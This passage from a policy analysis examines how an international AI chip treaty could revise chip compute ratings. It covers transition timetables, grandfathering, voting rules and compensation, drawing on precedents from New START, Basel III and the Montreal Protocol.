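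The two countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021 despite the dispute. But the inspections that the US argument depended on had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to allow them on its territory, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty. Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, reports that Russia accused the United States of a "material breach" over the conversions, though she and the experts she quotes attribute the suspension mainly to the war. In its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that more than 100 systems had been wrongly excluded under a treaty that fixed the balance "to within one weapon".

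The United States responded by ceasing to share its own data in March 2023 and its notifications of missile movements in June, according to the U.S. State Department (2025). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with the dispute unresolved. Six months later, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that the two governments had agreed on no new limits and were not holding talks.

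Other conversions under the same treaty caused much less trouble. The United States had earlier refitted four missile submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. Together they had 96 launch tubes, nearly as many items as Russia later disputed. The negotiators wrote these submarines into the treaty and gave Russia an initial exhibition of each one, plus up to six repeat inspections. They also agreed how the United States would show that its B-1 bombers no longer carried nuclear weapons. Because the United States converted every B-1, inspectors didn't have to tell nuclear ones from conventional ones. Russia's later complaint covered neither the submarines nor the B-1s, probably because both sides had settled these cases before signing and the converted weapons weren't kept alongside identical ones still in nuclear service.

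### What terms would suit Y?

The New START dispute is a reason not to let Y get under the cap by slowing its chips down. An Ascend with a firmware limit would stay in the same rack and look the same as an unrestricted one, and Y could remove the limit faster than a shipyard could refit a launch tube. If the parties allow such conversions at all, they should agree on the method and the test in advance, and give the other side a right to reject any conversion that fails.

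Sealing is a better form of partial disablement if Y moves the chips to a hall where nothing else runs. Y could seal 50,600 Ascends on the day the revision takes effect, and the treaty could count them as zero for a limited time. If a working chip failed, Y could replace it with a sealed one once the technical body had certified the failed chip's destruction. At 5,400 failures a year, the sealed stock would cover about nine years of replacements, although Y would probably want newer chips long before then. When the agreed time ended, Y would have to transfer any chips still sealed to another party or scrap them.

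Y would lose 4.2 per cent of its working chips immediately, and might ask for a waiver to keep them running until it had moved its workloads. The parties could reasonably grant one on the conditions Russia accepted in 1996, a freeze and extra inspections. They should also decide in advance what happens if Y misses the deadline. For example, Y could agree that inspectors will then seal the excess chips and that it may not install new ones until it has complied. Otherwise Y would have good reason to expect another negotiation and a higher limit, as Russia got.

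How much the parties can rely on seals depends on the size of the excess. If inspections collapsed as they did under New START, Y could reopen the hall and gain 44,000 units, which would put it 4.4 per cent over its cap. X could probably accept that risk. But under the either-or memory test with an unchanged cap, Y would be 920,000 units over. If it sealed all of that and the treaty then broke down, it could nearly double its running stock within days. With an excess that large, the parties would need to require that most of the chips be destroyed, or admit that the revision has made the old cap unworkable and negotiate a new one.

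## How much notice and time should a revision give?

However Y gets back under its cap, the parties must set a deadline. A revision needs three dates. The treaty body publishes the new ratings on the announcement date. Every chip that a party installs from the new-chip date onward counts at its new rating. By the stock date, a party's whole stock must fit under the cap at the new ratings. If all three dates fall on the same day, Y is 44,000 units over its cap as soon as the revision is announced. Spacing them years apart would leave the parties using ratings they no longer believe are accurate in the meantime.

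### When the gaps are too long or too short

A long gap before a new rating applies to new chips lets countries buy ahead, which is why US officials cut the notice for their 2023 chip rule. Besides buying chips up to its cap, Y could replace old chips early, which the cap doesn't limit. If each chip lasts five years, Y normally replaces 20,000 Ascends a month. Doubling that rate for six months would put an extra 120,000 new chips under the old rating. If installed chips kept that rating for life, Y would count 9,600 fewer units against its cap for as long as those chips lasted.

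A firm stock date removes most of this incentive, because chips bought ahead eventually count at the new rating. But Y has to believe the date will be enforced, and Russia's experience with the CFE flank limits suggests that a country that misses a deadline may get a higher limit. An early cut-off, as with grandfathering, would deny relief to any chip installed after the announcement.

If the gap is too short, an order that was reasonable when Y placed it can put Y over its limit. Suppose Y has a contract for 65,000 Ascends, which would take up 51,350 of its 52,000 free units at the old rating. If the new rating applies before they arrive, the chips will take up 56,550 units, and Y will have paid for about 5,200 chips that it can't install. The treaty could let orders keep the old rating if the owner registered them before the announcement.

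A long gap between the new-chip date and the stock date leaves computing power uncounted (96,000 units in Y's case), while a short one forces Y to switch off working chips before it has moved their work elsewhere. A short gap can also produce false breaches, in which a country has handed over its chips but the register still lists them. Suppose Y hands over 50,600 chips for destruction and inspectors can certify 5,000 a month. After six months, 20,600 of those chips are still on the register, and Y appears to be about 18,000 units over. The treaty should therefore judge Y by when it hands the chips over.

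### The Scher draft's 30 days and 120 days

The Scher draft treaty has a detailed timetable for its start but almost none for later changes. Article V gives each party 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its covered chip clusters and consolidate them in declared facilities. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100, so 120 days may be too short for the smallest ones.

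Article III lets the technical body's director-general immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, approves it. This emergency power doesn't extend to the formula for an H100-equivalent. If tests showed that one chip model trained AI twice as fast as its rating implied, the director-general couldn't double that rating overnight. Halving the cluster limit would have the same effect on that model, but it would also cover smaller clusters of every other model.

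Scher and colleagues think the limit may have to come down to 8 H100-equivalents. If the director-general made that change, a university with one server of eight H200s would immediately have a covered cluster, because the server's 1,128 gigabytes of memory is under the present limit of 1,280 but well over the new one of 640. Article V requires every covered cluster to be in a declared facility.

None of the other articles gives the university or its government time to comply. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on them. Article XV sets a 12-month notice period for a party leaving the agreement, but there is no equivalent for a party whose clusters have just become covered. The register needs updating only every 90 days, which might delay the paperwork but not the duty to have the server in the right place.

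The university cannot move the server without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and Article V forbids splitting up a cluster to escape coverage. Emergency transfers for safety or security reasons are an exception, though it is doubtful whether the exception was meant for this. The government could declare the server room a monitored facility, but if thousands of small owners needed the same treatment, inspectors would have more sites than they could watch. Meanwhile, another party could complain, and the government would have only five days to explain itself, compared with the 14 days' notice needed to move the server. If the Council then let the change lapse on day 30, the university could ask to have its server back.

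The drafters probably didn't consider this case, and a short clause would fix it. During the 30 days, owners of newly covered clusters would have to report their chips, admit inspectors and add nothing to the clusters. They could undo all of that if the change lapsed. If the Council approved the change, a new 120-day period for moving the chips would start on that day. Governments would need longer to find owners who don't come forward, since Scher and colleagues expect small clusters to be the hardest to locate.

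### How fast old chips lose weight

The stock date matters less if new chips soon swamp the old ones. Suppose a country's computing power grows by a factor of $g$ each year and it retires nothing. After $t$ years, the chips it had on the day of the revision make up this share of its total:

$$\text{old share} = g^{-t}$$

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If $g$ is 2.5, old chips make up 40 per cent of the total after one year and 16 per cent after two. The formula needs the growth of the installed stock rather than of sales, but the stock eventually grows at the same rate as sales if sales growth is steady and few chips retire. Epoch AI estimates that total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, which is very close to the sales figure. Growth could well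 slow, as it did after 2023, when quarterly additions were growing roughly sixfold a year according to Epoch AI.

A country at its cap can't dilute its old chips like this, because it can add a chip only when it removes one. If its chips last $L$ years and it bought them at a steady pace, the share of old chips falls linearly, to $1 - t/L$ after $t$ years. If chips last five years, the country replaces a fifth of its stock each year.

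| Old chips' share of computing power | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| At the cap, chips last five years | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| At the cap, chips last eight years | 88% | 75% | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| Just reached the cap after 2.5-fold growth, chips last five years | 98% | 95% | 85% | 61% | 0% |

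The last row may be the most realistic for a new treaty. A country whose stock grew 2.5-fold a year until it hit the cap has mostly young chips, about 61 per cent of them less than a year old. Very few wear out in the first three years, and then most of the stock needs replacing in the fourth and fifth. If a treaty relied on turnover to phase out old ratings, almost nothing would change for years.

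So a transition matters most to countries at or near their caps, while a country well below its cap can usually absorb the new ratings. However, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the world's stock, and the same applies to uncounted units. If Y had no cap and its total grew 2.5-fold a year, the 96,000 missing units would soon be a tiny fraction of that total, but the chips behind them could still do as much as before.

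### How long do the chips last?

Five years is an assumption, and people disagree about it, partly because company profits depend on it. A company that spreads the cost of a $40,000 chip over eight years instead of four halves the yearly expense (Rajgopal, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, 2026). According to 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Amazon has cut the assumed life of its data-centre equipment from six years to five, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet still used six in June 2026.

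The chip lifespan that matters for a treaty ends when owners actually switch the chips off. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a chip is finished once its electricity and cooling cost more than its work can earn, even if it still runs perfectly. Estimates based on this kind of reasoning tend to be short. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (DeStefano, 2025) puts the economic life of AI chips at three to five years, compared with a physical life of five to ten. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, expects chips to be used for training for 18 to 24 months and then for inference for another five years.

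Cloud companies' experience so far suggests longer lives. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100s nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. These periods run from launch, so chips bought later had shorter lives. The blogger Goedecke cites a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server, though cloud companies have an interest in saying that their equipment lasts. Software also helps old chips keep up. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) estimated that it could make a five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as when it was new.

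Bader also gives a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year, which alone would remove more than a third of a stock of chips in five years. Zeoli traces this widely quoted figure to a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s, which faults in the chips or their memory interrupted 220 times in 54 days. Most such faults need only a restart. At the US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, operators replaced less than 1 per cent of their chips a year.

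A binding cap would probably lead owners to keep chips even longer. Today, a company replaces old chips largely because new ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. At the cap, an owner has to remove as much rated computing power as a new chip adds, so replacing chips mainly saves electricity. The Scher draft would weaken that motive too, because Article VIII restricts research into more efficient AI chips. Eight-year lives therefore seem at least as plausible as five-year lives for a country in Y's position, and the parties shouldn't wait for owners to retire old chips on their own.

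### Phasing out the old rating in steps

Bank regulators have phased out an old rating on a fixed calendar before. A bank must have enough capital, which is money from shareholders and certain lenders that can absorb its losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards for banks in major economies, decided that some bonds and preferred shares should no longer count as capital. Banks had already issued them, and disqualifying them all at once would have left many banks short of capital.

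The rules, known as Basel III, set all three dates. Only instruments issued before 12 September 2010, when the committee announced the transition, qualified for relief. From 1 January 2013, when the new standard began, a bank could count at most 90 per cent of the old instruments it had outstanding on that date. The limit fell by ten percentage points each year until it reached zero in 2022.

The limit applied to the total, not to each instrument. Suppose a bank had $10 billion of old instruments at the start of 2013 and bought back $3 billion that year. It could count the remaining $7 billion in full through 2015, when the limit was 70 per cent of the original $10 billion. In 2016 it could count only $6 billion.

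Y's equivalent of the old instruments is the discount that its installed Ascends get from the old rating, which is 0.08 units per chip, or 96,000 units in all. Under the Basel schedule, Y could subtract at most 90 per cent of those 96,000 units from its total in the first year, 80 per cent in the second, and so on. It could never subtract more than 0.08 units for each old chip it still had. The table shows Y's total at the end of each year if it stays at 1.2 million Ascends.

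| Year | Most of the discount that may count | Y keeps every old chip | Y replaces a fifth of them each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 958,000 | 967,000 |
| 2 | 80% | 967,000 | 986,000 |
| 3 | 70% | 977,000 | 1,006,000 |
| 4 | 60% | 986,000 | 1,025,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 996,000 | 1,044,000 |
| 6 | 40% | 1,006,000 | 1,044,000 |
| 10 | 0% | 1,044,000 | 1,044,000 |

If Y replaces a fifth of its chips each year, the ten-year schedule has no effect. Turnover reduces Y's discount by twenty points a year, faster than the schedule does, so Y passes its cap after 2.7 years, just as it would if installed chips kept their old rating for life. The schedule affects Y only if it keeps its old chips, and even then Y stays under the cap for five years. Ten years is much too long for chips, though it may suit bonds, some of which have no repayment date.

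A faster version would work better. Suppose the allowed discount falls by a quarter on the new-chip date and by another quarter every six months. It would be gone after 18 months, less than half the 40 months that CFE gave its members. With 1.2 million Ascends, Y's total would be 972,000 units on the new-chip date, 996,000 after six months, 1,020,000 after 12 months and 1,044,000 after 18 months. To stay under the cap, Y would need to get rid of about 23,000 chips by month 12 and another 27,600 by month 18.

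Y could probably do this without switching off many working chips. If its chips last five years and it buys them at a steady rate, 360,000 of its Ascends will reach the end of their lives in those 18 months, and it only has to avoid replacing 50,600 of them. If Y had just reached its cap after a boom, as in the last row of the earlier table, only about 37,000 would reach the end of their lives in that time, and it would have to switch off about 14,000 more that still had years left.

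This schedule also gives Y little reason to pass off new chips as old. The limit falls faster than Y replaces its chips, so Y always has more old chips than it needs to claim the full allowed discount. Inspectors would therefore only have to confirm that Y still had enough old chips.

The steps help much less when a revision is large. Under the memory test, a country's 100,000 H20s would count as 120,000 units instead of 15,000, and the first quarter-step would raise the count to about 41,000. A country near its cap would have to switch off working chips on the first day. Smaller steps would prevent that, but if only 10% of the increase were added each year, more than half of it would still be uncounted in the fourth year.

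## Who has to agree to a revision that hurts one side?

These timetables assume that the parties have adopted the revision, but Y has good reason to block it. If the parties recount the whole stock and leave the cap alone, Y exceeds it. If they rebase both caps by the joint ratio, Y complies but loses about two thirds of its headroom. They can keep the caps equal and preserve all of Y's headroom only by raising both caps by Y's own ratio. A government in Y's position would probably veto anything less if it had the power to.

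Either the old rating would then stay in force, although all the parties knew that it ignored memory, or they would accept Y's terms, which would loosen the treaty. After five such revisions, the caps would be about 21 per cent larger relative to the combined stock than at the start.

### Two vetoes

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can propose a new definition of the H100-equivalent, but the United States and China, at first the only members of the Executive Council, can each veto it. Article III doesn't require them to give a reason, and either country could keep the old rating for as long as it liked.

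Scher and colleagues want consensus on revisions because it makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax its limits. That is an advantage, since a relaxed limit might be impossible to tighten again. But a veto only preserves the wording of a limit. Better software and new chips keep changing what the limit allows, so blocking every revision can also weaken the treaty.

Countries outside the Council can recommend amendments, but they have no vote and the Council can ignore them. The easiest revision to pass would therefore be one that hurts only a third country, for instance by raising the rating of a chip that neither power uses much. That country couldn't protect its chips by leaving, because Article XV requires a withdrawing state to give up its covered clusters or have them permanently disabled.

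The website version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has a very different rule. Its 15-member Council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. If the Council can't reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the rating of every chip in China or the United States. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that.

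Scher and colleagues mention a possible middle course, the Chemical Weapons Convention's easier procedure for administrative and technical changes. Such a change is approved if no country objects within 90 days of the Council's recommendation. If a country does object, the change goes to the full membership, which can decide by a two-thirds vote. Y would object, and would argue that a revision that puts a country over its cap isn't merely technical.

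### Voting on ozone weights

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed that a majority could overrule them on a number like a chip's rating. Each substance the protocol controls has an ozone-depleting potential, the damage a kilogram does to the ozone layer relative to a kilogram of the refrigerant CFC-11. A country's consumption is the sum of each substance's quantity times its potential, just as chip holdings are the sum of each chip type's quantity times its rating.

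Paragraph 9 of UNEP's *Article 2*, in the original 1987 text, sets out the procedure for adjustments. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the change, provided they account for at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and takes effect six months after the official notification unless the parties choose another date.

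The London Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), removed consumption from the voting rule. A two-thirds majority must now include a majority of the developing countries that have extra time to comply and a majority of the other countries. Either group can therefore block a change, but no single country can.

The older test would cause a problem in a chip treaty because a revised rating changes the holdings that decide the vote. Suppose ten small countries, each with 10,000 H100s, join X and Y, and a revision needs the support of parties with at least half of all holdings. Y has 49.1 per cent of the total at the old rating, so the others can pass the revision without it, but it has 51.1 per cent at the new rating and can block it. The delegates would have to agree on which rating to use for counting votes before they could vote on the revision. The London majorities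 avoid this because they only require counting countries.

Neither version would help if X and Y were the only parties, since two thirds of two countries is both of them. Voting works under the Montreal Protocol partly because it has 198 parties, according to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note. A chip treaty would need enough other members for a vote to pass even if X or Y objected, and both would have to accept the result.

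The parties have used this power to change an ozone-depleting potential at least once. In December 1995 they lowered the figure for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to UNEP's *Annex III*. According to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), the official notification followed in February 1996 and the new figure took effect on 1 January 1997. That was about five months later than the other changes the parties adopted at the same meeting.

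But lowering methyl bromide's ozone-depletion potential from 0.7 to 0.6 probably hurt no country, because the pesticide had its own limit, set as a percentage of each country's 1991 consumption. Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes that year and later had to keep to 75 per cent. At a potential of 0.7, its baseline is 700 weighted tonnes and its limit is 525, which allows 750 tonnes of the pesticide. At 0.6, the baseline is 600 and the limit is 450, which also allows 750 tonnes. The potential cancels out as long as the baseline uses the new figure too. A new potential for one of the CFCs would not have cancelled out in the same way, because several of them shared a limit, as different chip models would under a cap.

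In other cases the parties supplied values that the treaty had left open. The 1987 treaty listed the ozone-depleting potential of halon 2402, a fire-extinguishing chemical, as "to be determined", and the first meeting of the parties set it at 6.0 by consensus in UNEP's *Decision I/9*. The parties have also used paragraph 9 to change the limits, for example at Quito in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). The protocol is therefore good evidence that governments will agree to be bound by majority decisions on a conversion factor, but weak evidence that a country in Y's position would obey one.

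The halon case matters for new chips because, if a chip counts for nothing until the parties agree on its rating, a country that owns it gains by refusing to agree. A treaty should therefore give each new model a provisional rating from the existing formula on the day it goes on sale.

The parties cannot make every change by vote. When they extended the protocol in 2016 to HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate, they needed a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By July 2026, 173 of the 198 parties had ratified it. The UK Government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024) shows that the amendment also brought the gases' global warming potentials under paragraph 9, so the parties can now adjust those values by vote.

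A chip treaty would have a similar boundary, and its drafters could put Y's revision on either side of it. If an annex lists a rating for each chip model, moving the 910C from 0.79 to 0.87 changes one number in a table. If the treaty defines a rating as peak speed, adding memory to the rating changes the definition, and Y can insist that this requires an amendment and then decline to ratify it.

### Is a recount retroactive?

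Y might also object that the other parties are changing the rules after the event. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't bind a country in relation to an act that took place, or a situation that ended, before the treaty entered into force for that country, unless the parties intended otherwise.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, explained how far the rule goes in *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). It cited the International Court of Justice's refusal to accept a Greek claim under a 1926 treaty about events in 1922 and 1923. But if a situation began before a treaty and still exists afterwards, the treaty applies to it, and the commission did not regard this as retroactive. The European Commission of Human Rights, for instance, wouldn't examine official decisions that were complete before the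 European Convention took effect, but it would examine new proceedings or repeated applications of those decisions after that date.

Y has finished buying the chips but still has them, so counting them at 0.87 from the date of the revision is not retroactive in the legal sense. Declaring that Y was in breach last year because its restated total was over the cap would be retroactive. The parties could agree to that too, since the commission accepted that parties may give a treaty retroactive effect, but they would have to make the intention clear.

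Article 28 was written for new treaties, and a revision under a treaty's own procedure is closely analogous but not identical. Still, it makes sense to copy the distinction into a revision clause.

### What does relying on the old rating entitle Y to?

Y can still say that the recount is unfair. Its argument has three premises.

1. Y relied on the old rating when it bought its chips.
2. It was reasonable to do so.
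3. A party that reasonably relies on a rule shouldn't bear the cost when the rule changes.

If all three are true, Y shouldn't bear the cost of the revision.

The first premise covers fewer chips than it seems to. Y relied on the old rating only if it would have acted differently had it known about the new one. At the new rating of 0.87 units each, Y would have reached its cap at about 1,149,000 Ascends, so it can fairly say that the old rating led it to buy the last 51,000. It would presumably have bought the rest anyway, and it can't have relied on a treaty rating for any chips it owned before the treaty existed. Y could make the broader claim that it would never have accepted a cap of 1,000,000 if it had expected memory to count, which may be true but is much harder to check.

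Whether the side hurt by a revision had relied reasonably on the old rules depends on what it could have known and when. The Montreal negotiators turned this into a test that officials could apply. Paragraph 6 of the UNEP text let an industrialised country add the output of an unfinished factory to its 1986 baseline if the factory was under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the date of the protocol, and provided for in national legislation before 1 January 1987. The country also had to finish the factory by the end of 1990 and keep its consumption within half a kilogram per person. A chip treaty could similarly protect data centres that had a signed contract and an approved budget before the revision was formally proposed, up to a ceiling.

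The third premise is the weakest. Excusing Y from the burden shifts it to X, which agreed to its own cap on the understanding that the treaty would hold Y to a certain amount of computing power, and which now faces more. X relied on the old rating just as reasonably as Y did, so the premise would require sparing both countries. Since that is impossible, it supports at most sharing the burden. It doesn't give Y a veto either, just as a family whose house is in the way of a new road can usually claim compensation but can't stop the road.

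The legal scholar Louis Kaplow went further in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He treats a possible change in the law as a risk like any other, such as a fall in demand. Investors will take that risk into account only if they expect to bear the loss themselves. On this view, compensation, exemptions for existing assets and delays are all flawed because they insure people against a change they could have prepared for.

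If Y thinks there is an even chance that the parties will add memory to the rating, it should plan as if each new Ascend will count for 0.83 units. If Y knows that its installed chips will keep their old rating, it will plan on 0.79, however likely the revision is. For an H20, even a 30 per cent chance of a memory test raises the expected rating from 0.15 to 0.465. A buyer who bears that risk will therefore count each chip as about three times as many treaty units, while a buyer who expects relief will go on filling data centres with H20s.

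Kaplow's argument fits a treaty less well than domestic law. Investors can diversify or buy insurance. Y can buy a mixture of chips or keep some headroom, but nobody will insure it against a vote. The argument also works best when a revision reflects something true about the chips. If Y expects X to push through whatever formula hurts Y most, Y will put its effort into predicting X's diplomacy. And a legislature can impose a new law on an unwilling investor, whereas a treaty revision may need Y's consent. Some relief may be needed to get Y's vote, even if it makes Y less careful next time.

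Philosophers have debated a related question, whether countries that emitted more greenhouse gas in the past should have larger emission rights. Luc Bovens, in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011), compares the atmosphere with common land. He argues that people who began using the land when there was plenty for everyone did nothing wrong, so their existing use deserves some weight when it becomes scarce. The argument doesn't fit Y's case well, because permitted computing power was already scarce when Y bought the chips. X and Y had agreed how to divide it, and their dispute is about how much of it Y has used.

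Carl Knight's argument in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014) applies better to chips. Knight points out that people in a high-emitting country usually face higher costs in cutting emissions to a given level, and that several mainstream theories of justice therefore give them a claim to extra resources. Similarly, if the cap stayed the same, Y would have to give up 50,600 working chips and X would give up none. But Y's extra burden ends when the chips wear out, so the argument supports relief that fades over a few years, but not a permanently higher cap.

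### Agreeing on the rule in advance

Negotiators could try to avoid the quarrel by fixing the revision rule when they write the treaty. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people find it easier to agree on a general rule when they can't tell how it will affect them later. X and Y would be only partly in that position. Y's engineers know that the 910C has more bandwidth relative to its speed than an H100, so Y would know which side a future memory test would hurt. The two sides would be uncertain only about chips, and uses of chips, that are still some years away.

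An **automatic formula** would take the decision away from the delegates. The treaty could set the weights for speed and memory, have the technical body update the ratings from published specifications each year, and apply the joint ratio to the caps. This would handle routine updates well, but it would not cover a property missing from the formula, such as the speed of the links between chips. Adding such a property is the kind of change most likely to cause a dispute. Kyoto's rule, which postponed new warming potentials to the next commitment period, was also automatic, but installed chips would still be in use when the next period began.

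The parties could leave new properties to the technical body and let its decision stand unless both X and Y reject it. The World Trade Organization handles rulings on trade disputes this way, so the losing country can't block a ruling by itself. But the United States, unhappy with the organisation's appeals body, blocked the appointment of new members, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear a case. Y could do something similar under the Scher draft, because the director-general who sets the ratings needs the approval of both powers.

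A **limit on the size of each change** would reassure Y that no single vote could do it serious harm. With a limit of 5 per cent a year, the 910C's rating could rise to about 0.83 in the first year, which would put Y at about 995,000 units, still under its cap. It would reach 0.87 in the second year. But the most inaccurate ratings would take the longest to correct. An H20 would need 43 years to get from 0.15 to 1.2 at 5 per cent a year, and ten years at 25 per cent.

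**Compensation in headroom** looks more promising for a revision like Y's. Joint rebasing leaves X with more headroom than before and Y with less. If X then lends Y about 38,600 units of its cap, Y returns to its pre-revision share of 31 per cent of the two countries' combined headroom, and the combined cap is no higher than under joint rebasing alone.

| | X's cap | Y's cap | X's headroom | Y's headroom |
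|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 116,000 | 52,000 |
| Joint ratio | 1,061,000 | 1,061,000 | 162,000 | 17,000 |
| Joint ratio with the loan | 1,022,000 | 1,099,000 | 123,000 | 55,000 |

The caps are unequal at first, so the loan should expire. If Y returns a fifth of it each year, the caps are equal again after five years, and Y never has to switch off a chip as long as it doesn't use the borrowed headroom for new ones. X ends up with more headroom than it started with. Both sides could vote for that, even if each has a veto.

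The Montreal parties also compensated countries for consenting, but with money. The London Amendment set up a fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries. Under the UNEP text, a developing country that couldn't comply because the help was inadequate could notify the secretariat, and the other parties could not start non-compliance procedures against it until they had met to decide what to do. A loan of headroom needs no fund, but X must have headroom to spare and gain enough from the revision to be willing to lend it.

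X would refuse if the revision were large. Under the either-or memory test, the loan would have to be about 469,000 units, leaving Y with a cap of 2,000,000 and X with one of 1,062,000. A rule written in advance probably wouldn't survive a result like that, because the losing country could leave the treaty or ignore it.

For changes too large for the formula, the treaty should at least make blocking a revision less attractive. Once the technical body has found that a rating is badly out of date, new chips of that model could count at the proposed rating while the parties negotiate over the installed ones. Only the technical body should be able to trigger this rule, because otherwise X could disrupt Y's purchases by proposing a new rating. Under the rule, a country with 100,000 H20s could add more only at 1.2 units each, but its existing H20s would still count for 105,000 units too few until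 the parties reached a deal.
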